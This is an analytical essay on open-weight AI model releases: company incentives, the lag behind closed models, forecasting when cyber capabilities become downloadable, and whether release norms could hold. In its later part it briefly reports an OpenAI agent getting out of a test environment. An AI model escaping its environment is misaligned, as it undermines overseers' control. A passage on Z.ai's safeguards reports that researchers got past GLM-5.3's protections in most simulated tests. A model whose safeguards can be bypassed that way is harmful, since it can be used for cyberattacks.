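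Stronger models tend to have stricter terms. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is more restrictive than its licence for Kimi K2, and Z.ai added the security review after releasing GLM-5.2 without one. The review isn't a fee, so it could reflect concern about misuse, although it applies only to very large companies, which aren't the most likely to use a model for crime. For small models, the terms have become looser. Google reserved the right to remotely restrict use of the first three generations of Gemma, then released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. One would expect this pattern if firms tighten their licences as R rises.

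DeepSeek is again the exception. It has no chips or cloud service to sell alongside its models, and it isn't releasing them to earn hosting fees, because its permissive licence lets other companies host them without paying.

A revenue gate also has to be enforceable, and RedMonk points out that courts haven't settled whether copyright covers model weights. If it doesn't, licences that rely on copyright may fail, and a developer would have to show that a host had agreed to a contract. If a court rejected the gate, Moonshot might keep its next model closed, while Nvidia would lose almost nothing because it doesn't charge hosts.

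### Whether diffusion needs complements

Either the complement sellers or the four startups alone could have kept open weights fairly close to the frontier in 2026. Without any models from Nvidia, Alibaba, Meta, Google and IBM, people could still download Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's models. Without the startups' models, they would still have Muse Spark Open and Qwen 3.8-Max, which RedMonk groups with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 among the summer's most impressive open models.

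This exercise makes each group look more independent than it is. Developers learn from each other's published methods, so without Alibaba's work the startups' models might have been worse or come out later. Alibaba and Meta would also have faced less competition without the startups, and might have published less.

Challengers that lack customers, computing power or a reputation can gain enough from releasing weights even without a complement, at least until they catch up. The claim may therefore be right that capabilities will keep spreading but wrong about the main reason. An analyst who watches only firms with a chip, cloud or advertising business will miss many of the firms most likely to release weights.

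Complement sellers also affect how other firms' models reach users. Most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 get access to it through companies that rent out computing.

Complement sellers can also pay for models they don't build. Poolside had released models under an open licence before Nvidia agreed to pay for its technology and invest in the company. If investors become less willing to fund startups that give their weights away, more of these startups may turn to chip and cloud companies for money. A laboratory with no complement of its own could then keep publishing weights because a complement seller was funding it.

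## Forecasting when a capability reaches open weights

To predict when a capability will become downloadable, an analyst needs to know which firms are willing to publish their models' weights, when a closed model first had the capability, and how long open-weight models usually take to catch up. The forecast has six steps.

1. Name the capability and choose a test for it.
2. Find the date when a closed model first passed the test.
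3. Apply a range of plausible lags, based on past ones.
4. Adjust the range for which developers are able and willing to publish.
5. Repeat the estimate under different assumptions about those developers.
6. Write questions that later events can settle.

### Choosing a test and a starting date

In August 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that the AI industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 that same month. Whether GLM-5.3 already met that expectation depends on what "dangerous" means, so a forecast should start from a test that a model either passes or fails.

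GLM-5.3 is also the best precedent so far. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and reports that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and delayed the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The lag between Mythos Preview's announcement and the open weights was therefore about 140 days. During that time, selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

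A broader test gives a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on an index of cyber ability. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release was early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 could apparently do the kind of work that made Mythos Preview alarming, but not as well. The five-month figure is therefore the better one for forecasting when attackers can build such exploits at all, while matching Mythos Preview's full ability would take longer.

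### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or eight ECI points.

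"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. Requiring the open model's main estimate to be higher raised the average lag to six months. In October 2025, Epoch AI had reported an average lag of three months for the period since January 2023.

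*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, which keeps a common scale over time. The lag is the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as the open model and the day the open model's weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 71 |
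| DeepSeek R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and it was still the best open-weight model on 3 December. By then it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by one day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

Open models' lag behind closed models is shorter when measured on release days than when averaged over every day, because the gap grows between releases. Suppose a new open model comes out every 90 days and is 60 days behind at release. The gap grows to 150 days before the next release and averages 105. If closed models improve steadily, a new capability also takes an average of 105 days to reach open weights, because it has to wait for an open release that includes it. Daily averages are therefore the better basis for a forecast.

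Both methods can still understate the lag for a particular capability. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 in January and its successor scores 120 in April. An open model that scores 105 in June counts as two months behind, because the best closed model first passed 105 in April. But if no open model reaches 120 until October, open models take six months to match the April model. The difference matters most for dangerous capabilities that arrive in a sudden jump.

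On 30 April 2026, the best open models were three to six points behind the leading closed ones on another index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). To convert that gap into months, an analyst needs to know how fast closed models gain points.

Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months from data on task length collected by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's task length is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means that they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can:

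**lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio of task lengths) = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months**

Mozilla also finds that open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But a prediction based on a similar gap has already failed. Dborin, in *Prediction*, measured the lag on an Artificial Analysis index and predicted that a frontier open-source model would come out on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

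A forecast also needs a range. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* lists lags from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3. Only 23 of the 324 open models in the data beat every open model before them, so most releases don't affect the forecast. Astral Codex Ten puts the lag at about six months and says it has been stable for several years. Six months is a reasonable middle value, but the lag isn't very stable if it has ranged from two months to almost ten.

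### Why the estimates differ

The estimated lag for a single model can double depending on the test. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026 on the general index that yaroslavvb used. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model's hacking skills in two ways and got lags of four months and almost seven months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 narrow tasks, such as analysing a program or finding a weakness in a website. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on multi-step attacks in simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which is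 almost seven months older.

AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag of about seven months for a very different skill, reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. An analyst should expect a longer lag for long or unusual tasks than a general index suggests.

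Open models may also look better on public benchmarks than they are. Epoch AI cites evidence that they do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Developers can also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported for it. Artificial Analysis' own index ranked Kimi K3 below GPT-5.6 Sol, although Moonshot's results suggested that the company had caught up with OpenAI.

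Old benchmarks also make the lag hard to measure, because a test can't reveal a gap between leading models once they all get nearly full marks. SemiAnalysis divides the history of open models into eras and compares Llama 2, from 2023, with its rivals on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. Using each era's own benchmarks makes the comparison within that era fairer, but makes it harder to tell whether the lag has grown or shrunk.

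These measurements all exclude models that the leading laboratories have not released publicly. Amazon Ergo's score matched a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier, on 9 June 2026. If Mythos Preview was already that capable when Anthropic announced it in April, Ergo was more than 238 days behind the frontier, because 238 days counts only from the announcement and Anthropic had the model before then.

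The months a lab keeps a capability secret don't necessarily delay its open release. They make the lag behind the true frontier longer than the public figure, but they have already passed when outsiders first hear of the capability. An analyst who counts from an announcement should use past lags that also start from announcements. Adding the longer, internal lag to the announcement date would count the secret months twice.

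Secrecy can also distort the trend in the measured lag. If closed laboratories released nothing for six months while open developers continued at their usual pace, the measured lag could fall to zero even if the laboratories' internal models were as far ahead as ever.

A withheld model may also be harder to copy, because outsiders can't use its answers for distillation. But the one good precedent gives little reason to expect a long delay, since GLM-5.3 arrived less than five months after Mythos Preview even though Anthropic had restricted access. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, but it warns that its newer figures don't predict whether open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

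### From downloadable to usable

Most people who download the weights of a very large model can't run it on their own computers. The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which fill 1.1 terabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 14 chips, which in practice means two servers with eight chips each. Compressing each parameter to half a byte makes the model fit on one server, usually with some loss of quality.

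At the $25,000 per chip implied by the earlier estimate for Llama 3.1-405B, the chips would cost $200,000 to $400,000, though renting them costs much less.

A dangerous model may also be much smaller than Ergo. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. That is about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, so the model fits easily on one eight-chip server. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks with about $1,000 of computing, which few serious attackers would find too expensive.

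Many people will use open models through hosting companies without downloading them. A host can filter requests and keep records, as a closed developer can. But several hosts usually offer the same model, and a customer who dislikes their rules can rent a server and run a private copy. Hosted access is also cheap. AISI estimates that one long run in its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with $85 for the closed Claude models.

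Z.ai's safeguards probably add little delay. Baptista and Chen report that the safeguards included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. But Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells a competing closed model, though AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

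A capability usually reaches home computers later than it reaches open weights. Willison (2025) quotes Artificial Analysis' finding that the best model for a single H100 in August 2025 had 120 billion parameters, while the best for a consumer graphics card had 20 billion. According to Epoch AI, models that fit on consumer cards match the frontier within a year. A forecast should therefore specify who will be able to use the capability. For an organised group, the weights' release date is a good approximation of when it can do so. For a person with only a gaming computer, an analyst might allow about a year from the capability's first appearance in a closed model.

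### What the complement incentive adds to the trend

Extending the trend assumes that the current publishers will keep releasing weights. Zhipu and Moonshot made all four of the 2026 releases on Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models, and neither has a large older business to fund more releases. If they stopped, a lag calculated from their releases would be a poor guide to the next lag.

The argument from complements helps predict which companies might take over releasing open-weight models. Amazon's cloud chief had been reluctant to give expensive models away, but the company released Ergo on 1 December 2026, and it became the best American open-weight model on Raschka's measure. Nvidia is another candidate, and its first Nemotron 4 model is due in early 2027.

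AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* points out that five other major laboratories already had competitive open models when Meta kept Muse Spark closed. But some of those laboratories had no complement to sell. It is still unknown whether complement sellers could make up for the loss of Moonshot and Zhipu.

The incentive also suggests that their models won't necessarily reach the frontier, because a complement seller gains by improving on what customers can already download. Interconnects describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up" with closed ones, which keep making more valuable tasks possible. But once an open model can do a task, the cost of that task falls sharply. A chip or cloud company can profit from the extra use even if customers still pay someone else for the hardest work.

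Ergo only partly fits this. It was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it didn't improve on the best free model. But it gave customers who avoid Chinese models a better option. Amazon may have aimed for that market, or it may have been unable to build anything stronger.

If Chinese releases slowed, complement sellers would have more reason to publish weights, but they would face less competition from other open models. Their releases might therefore continue but fall further behind the closed frontier.

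The size of the lag can't be predicted from the incentive alone, because the payoff formula compares gains and costs for a given model and doesn't include how long the firm will take to build it. The lag also depends on the firm's chips, budget and staff, and on how fast the closed laboratories improve. Meta and Amazon both profit mainly from something other than selling models, yet Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind at release and Ergo was 175.

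### A worked example

Suppose that on 5 December 2026 a closed model becomes the first to break into a simulated company network with active defenders, without human help, in at least five of ten runs. The event and the forecast numbers that follow are illustrative.

Lags can't be negative, and a few are very long, so a lognormal distribution is a convenient choice. If m is the median lag in months, σ the spread and Φ the standard normal cumulative distribution, then

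**P(weights public within t months) = Φ(ln(t/m) / σ)**

In the first scenario, the trend continues. The cyber measurements range from four to seven months. The median here is six months, toward the upper end, because this test involves a long attack and perhaps a sudden jump in ability. Setting σ to 0.54 gives an 80% range of three to twelve months, so Z.ai's two-week delay for safety checks would make little difference.

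In the second scenario, Chinese developers slow down, perhaps because of the American chip rule of November 2026, and complement sellers supply open models in their place. Chip limits may slow Chinese laboratories without stopping them, since Zhipu trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei's chips, according to AI Central. Raschka places the best American open model about three months behind the best Chinese one. Adding those three months, plus one more because there would be fewer published Chinese methods to learn from, brings the median to ten months. The spread stays the same.

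In the third scenario, complement sellers also hold back any model that passes the test, so other developers have to wait until they can afford to build one. If the cost of matching a fixed capability fell to a third of its previous level each year, a developer with a ninth of the leaders' budget would have to wait two years. The median is therefore 24 months. The σ of 0.72 gives a wide 80% range because it's hard to say who would publish the model.

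The last row combines the scenarios, with chances of 60%, 25% and 15%.

| Scenario | Median | 80% range | Within 6 months | Within 12 months | Within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 6 months | 3–12 months | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Chinese developers slow down and complement sellers fill in | 10 months | 5–20 months | 17% | 63% | 95% |
| Complement sellers also hold back | 24 months | 10–60 months | 3% | 17% | 50% |
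| Weighted combination | 8 months | 3.5–23 months | 35% | 72% | 91% |

The combined median is around the end of July 2027, which is later than the trend alone implies because the two slower scenarios together have a 40% chance.

The probability assigned to each scenario is a judgement about who is able and willing to publish model weights. One willing firm is enough, so the third scenario requires every capable firm to hold back. It should get a low probability unless a shared obstacle, such as a government order, is likely.

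Over the next six months, the forecast depends more on the estimated lag than on firms' willingness to release weights. Cutting the median lag in the first scenario from six months to four raises the chance of a release within six months from 35% to 51%. Doubling the weight of the third scenario to 30%, at the expense of the first, lowers it only to 28%. Over twelve months, willingness matters more. The shorter lag raises the chance from 72% to 77%, while the heavier weight on the third scenario lowers it to 61%. Someone planning emergency patches should therefore spend more time measuring the lag, and someone planning legislation should spend more time studying firms' willingness to release.

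### Writing questions that events can settle

The example can be turned into a question with a clear answer: by 5 December 2027, will anyone have deliberately published the weights of a model that passes the test in at least five of ten runs? The forecast is 72%. The question needs a named evaluator and a rule for how it resolves if nobody runs the test. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are natural choices for evaluator. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks when it was released, but well behind the strongest closed American models.

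Another question can test the argument from complements more directly. If Moonshot and Zhipu publish no new flagship for six months, will a firm that earns most of its profit from chips, cloud computing or advertising publish a model better than any open model already available? A release would support the prediction that such firms keep supplying open models, while the lack of one would suggest that they had relied on others to release them.

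The Brier score is a simple way to grade the answers. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 72% scores 0.08 if the release happens and 0.52 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. One question isn't enough to distinguish skill from luck, so an analyst should forecast several capabilities and dates.

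The absence of a release is also evidence. If nobody has published such a model by June 2027, the chance that the trend is continuing falls from 60% to 46%, and the chance that complement sellers are also holding back rises from 15% to 22%. The chance of a release by December 2027 then falls from 72% to 58%, even if no firm has announced a policy change.

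## Judging whether a release norm would hold

The slowest scenario in that forecast requires every firm able to build a dangerous model to hold it back. Without a law, only a release norm could bring that about. Five questions help an analyst judge whether a proposed norm would hold:

1. Which firms could break it?
2. What would each of them gain?
3. How soon would others see a breach?
4. What penalty could follow, and would it come in time?
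5. Who controls a bottleneck, meaning something a firm needs in order to profit from a breach?

A single release is enough to break a norm against releasing weights, so whether the norm holds depends most on the firm with the most to gain from a release. The norm can fail even if every firm takes it seriously. If five firms each have a 95% chance of keeping it in any given year, and they decide independently, it has a 77% chance of surviving one year and a 46% chance of surviving three.

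### Why deterrence has to come before the release

Companies that illegally agree to keep prices high have a similar problem, because each could earn more by secretly undercutting the others. They can sometimes hold the agreement together by threatening a price war. Cheating is easier to detect with model weights, since everyone knows within hours that a firm has published them, while secret discounts may go unnoticed for months. But it is harder to punish, because no punishment can undo a release the way a price war can make a cheater raise its prices again.

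Retaliating in kind doesn't work either. If a chip company breaks the norm and its rivals respond by publishing their own models, customers have more free models to run on the first company's chips. The penalty has to come from somebody else, such as a customer, a host or a government.

A norm also raises the reward for breaking it. In the earlier worked example, the chip seller lost $0.1 billion by publishing a model slightly better than the free ones and gained $7.6 billion by publishing one well ahead of them. If every other developer holds back, the free models stay weak, so a release that would have lost the seller money could become profitable. The last firm to be persuaded therefore has a stronger incentive to publish than it would without a norm.

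Let B be the firm's release payoff without any penalty. If the firm expects a penalty D with probability q after t years, and discounts future costs at a rate r, it keeps the norm only when

**qD / (1 + r)^t > B**

For the chip seller, B is $7.6 billion. An immediate and certain penalty would have to exceed that amount. A penalty with a 50% chance of arriving a year later would have to exceed about $16.7 billion, at a 10% discount rate.

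The firm also has to believe the enforcer will carry out its threat. Once the weights are public, doing so burdens the enforcer and undoes none of the harm. The enforcer's main remaining reason to act is to protect the norm for the next dangerous capability.

Developers often leave a short interval before releasing weights in which others can still act. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers examined the model's hacking skills while the weights were still private (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It was well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, so we can't tell whether a more alarming result would have stopped the release.

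### Applying the questions to one norm

One possible norm would forbid publishing any model that can break into a defended company network without human help, which is the capability in the forecasting example. The table gives rough judgements for six firms that might one day be able to violate this norm.

| Firm | What it would gain from a breach | Who could make it pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chip sales, which rise most if nobody else publishes | Large customers, US government |
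| Amazon | Hosting revenue, especially from customers who avoid Chinese models | Cloud customers, US government |
| Meta | Influence over developers, minus lost sales of access | US government, its own directors |
| Alibaba | Hosting revenue, minus lost sales of its flagship | Chinese government, foreign cloud customers |
| Moonshot | Users, attention and fees from hosts | Chinese government, investors, hosts |
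| Z.ai | Users and attention | Chinese government, investors |

Moonshot and Z.ai could probably break the norm first, since they published several of the strongest open models of 2026. Nvidia might gain the most from a breach. No enforcer has power over all six, so the norm would need support from both the US and Chinese governments, or from enough customers and hosts to compensate for not having that support.

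### What became of the Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. At least six were complement sellers: Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Samsung. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, also signed. Nvidia, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not among the sixteen, though the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

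*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) has no clause on open weights. Signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, "in the extreme," not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Publishing weights is one way to deploy a model, so the promise should cover it. Signatories must also consider how well their safeguards work where people will use the model. A firm that did this honestly would find an open release harder to justify than a closed one, because users can remove the safeguards once they have the weights.

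But each firm sets its own thresholds, and the commitments include no penalty for crossing them. They also cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models." If that means the best models at any given time, the commitments exempt the models that complement sellers have most reason to publish, because publishing is most profitable for a firm somewhat behind the best closed models. If it means the best models of May 2024, the commitments cover every strong model since. The wording allows either reading.

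There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. At the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not provided this access by late April 2024.

Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 shows that the Seoul text gives signatories no common standard for judging whether one of them has broken its commitment. Zhipu tested the model and held back the weights for two weeks, yet Anthropic's researchers still got past the model's safeguards in most of their tests. Whether the release broke Zhipu's commitment depends on a threshold that Zhipu chose.

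The commitments may have encouraged better preparation. OpenAI, another signatory, delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 and trained a version for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. Transformer notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. But OpenAI had better models to sell, so it lost little by delaying a free one.

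OpenAI released gpt-oss because it judged that doing so didn't pose "substantially" greater danger than existing models. That standard is sensible for one release, but it allows more danger as releases accumulate. If each release may exceed the best existing model by 5%, the tenth can be 63% above the starting point without any developer breaking the rule. A complement seller that wants to publish can also wait for a less careful firm to raise the baseline.

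### Limits proposed by model sellers

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both set out ways to slow AI development. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

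OpenAI would measure capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested this a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually appear in a test passage,

**perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)**

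A model that gives every correct token a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can measure its perplexity without the developer's help, so a breach of the norm would be easy to prove. But outsiders could measure it only after the release, unless the developer gave them earlier access.

The proposal leaves most of the checklist unaddressed. Constantin points out that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respect it or what would happen to one that didn't. Altman and Brockman want "every frontier lab" to make the commitment, which would include a chip or advertising company that trained a frontier model. But Nvidia and Amazon currently publish models well behind the frontier, so a limit there wouldn't affect them until they caught up.

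Such a limit could even bring open models closer to the frontier. If the leading laboratories waited at the limit for six months while everyone else continued, a five-month lag would disappear. The gap might close more slowly, because developers that rely on distillation need better models to learn from. OpenAI wants shared rules partly so that caution doesn't put a laboratory at a disadvantage. When one of its agents got out of a test environment in September, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, by its own account "at a real competitive cost." A pause wouldn't hurt a chip company in the same way, since it can sell to whichever laboratories continue.

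Anthropic's measures are more definite, but they bind only Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, paused model launches and gave outside evaluators access like that of employees. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. The training delay does address theft, because Anthropic wanted time to secure its weights, and a thief could put a frontier model on the internet even if every firm kept the norm.

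Anthropic hopes other companies will follow its example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. Other companies then take more interest in those practices, and he sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. He also points to a White House accord that recommended steps like embedded evaluators across the industry.

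This could influence a complement seller that needs the same researchers. Nvidia, for example, was hiring more than 100 engineers from Poolside. But some researchers prefer to work where they can publish, so recruitment can also reward openness. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters. Customers who buy chips for speed and price also have little reason to ask how cautiously the seller releases models.

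A larger gap is that an American norm wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk from superintelligence very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. The same objection applies to published weights, because an American norm can't keep a capability private for longer than Chinese developers need to build and publish it.

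### The July letter and its signatories

Complement sellers made their own case for open weights in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter of 24 July 2026. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) notes that the letter came a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, when policymakers in Washington were discussing a crackdown on Chinese AI, though it mentions neither China nor Moonshot.

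Its signatories argue that open weights let small firms and universities use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect more competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as in models, and they want customers to be able to change providers without losing what they have built. On security, they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have, and that many outside researchers will find more faults than one company can. They add that a few closed models would create single points of failure.

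In the letter, Nvidia and the other signatories also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks." They accept that a developer loses control of released weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that the government shouldn't prohibit open weights, but that doesn't settle whether a developer should withhold an unusually dangerous model or test it before release.

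They would tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms" rather than assume that closed systems are safer. This fits badly with their own concession, because if policymakers wait until a published model has caused serious harm, it will be too late to recall the model. The comparison with open-source software has a similar weakness. Publishing a software flaw helps because users can install the fix, but an attacker can keep using a model's old weights.

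Twenty-five companies and groups signed the open-weights letter on the first day. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among them, and notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend. Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had signed by 28 July, but Anthropic never did, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026).

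On 27 July, Nvidia followed the letter with the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founding members include SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and more than 25 other companies. According to Axios, the alliance calls for open research and asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities." Nvidia said the world needs both closed and open models. The alliance looks more like a group for shared research and lobbying than a release norm, although its members could test each other's models.

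The first day's signatories fit the argument from complements well. Many sell chips, cloud services or software, and the three most prominent absentees had the leading closed models. But OpenAI and Google signed a weekend later, when they still earned their money in the same way, so the source of their revenue can't explain why they changed their minds. They may have disliked looking isolated, and signing didn't oblige any company to publish anything. Meta, one of the first to sign, later kept Muse Wonder closed.

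A signature also doesn't show whether people inside a company disagree. Scientific American reports that in the month OpenAI signed, its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape." Not signing is weak evidence too. Apple isn't on the final list, even though free models that run on personal computers could help it sell those computers.

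### How to weigh interested testimony

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). One could equally accuse Nvidia of praising openness to sell chips. Because both companies argue for what would benefit them, an analyst should learn little from the fact that they make these arguments, though either argument could still be true.

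Bayes' rule shows how little. The odds that a claim is true change by the ratio

**P(firm makes the statement | claim true) / P(firm makes the statement | claim false)**

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is too dangerous to publish. If a model seller would warn of the danger 90% of the time when it is real and 80% of the time when it isn't, a warning raises the estimate only to 53%. If a chip seller would give the same warning 30% of the time when the danger is real and 5% of the time when it isn't, its warning raises the estimate to 86%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why statements against a firm's interest deserve more weight.

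Both sides made concessions. The letter's signatories admitted that nobody can take released weights back. Anthropic replied on 27 July that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that had never been his aim.

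The measures Amodei does support still match Anthropic's interests. He wants tighter controls on chips for China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would hold back some of Anthropic's strongest competitors. The third would apply to Anthropic as well, but a large company can afford testing more easily than a small one. He welcomes recent industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

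Employees' statements are somewhat more informative than their companies'. On 28 July, four days after the open-weights letter, more than a thousand people at frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to create ways to pace AI development. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists Pachocki, Amodei and Ilya Sutskever among the signatories. A slowdown could reduce the value of their shares, although it could also protect the companies already in the lead.

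Commentators have interests too. Lambert's Interconnects AI and Mozilla signed the open-weights letter. Their measurements can still be good, and anyone can check the method, but their support for open models is weaker evidence than their data.

Apart from motives, the main disagreement is whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. The letter's signatories think they do, and Hugging Face's experience in July supports them, since it could get only open models to analyse its attack logs. But the closed models' rules were partly at fault, and the developers could fix this by giving verified defenders better access.

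Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and his main example is biology. A capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending a population against it would take years. In software, defenders can publish a patch in days, though attackers may use the flaw before everyone installs it. The two sides may both be right about different dangers, so an analyst should compare how long attackers and defenders need in each field.

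A norm would probably also cost complement sellers the least in biology. Few chip or cloud customers need a general-purpose model to include knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous, so removing it would reduce demand very little. Hacking skill is harder to remove because it overlaps with the programming skill that customers pay for. A narrow norm on biological weapons therefore has a better chance of holding than a general limit on capability.

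### Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material

Moonshot, however, showed some restraint even on hacking. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the model's training data and practice environments while keeping general coding skills. Its stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability," according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

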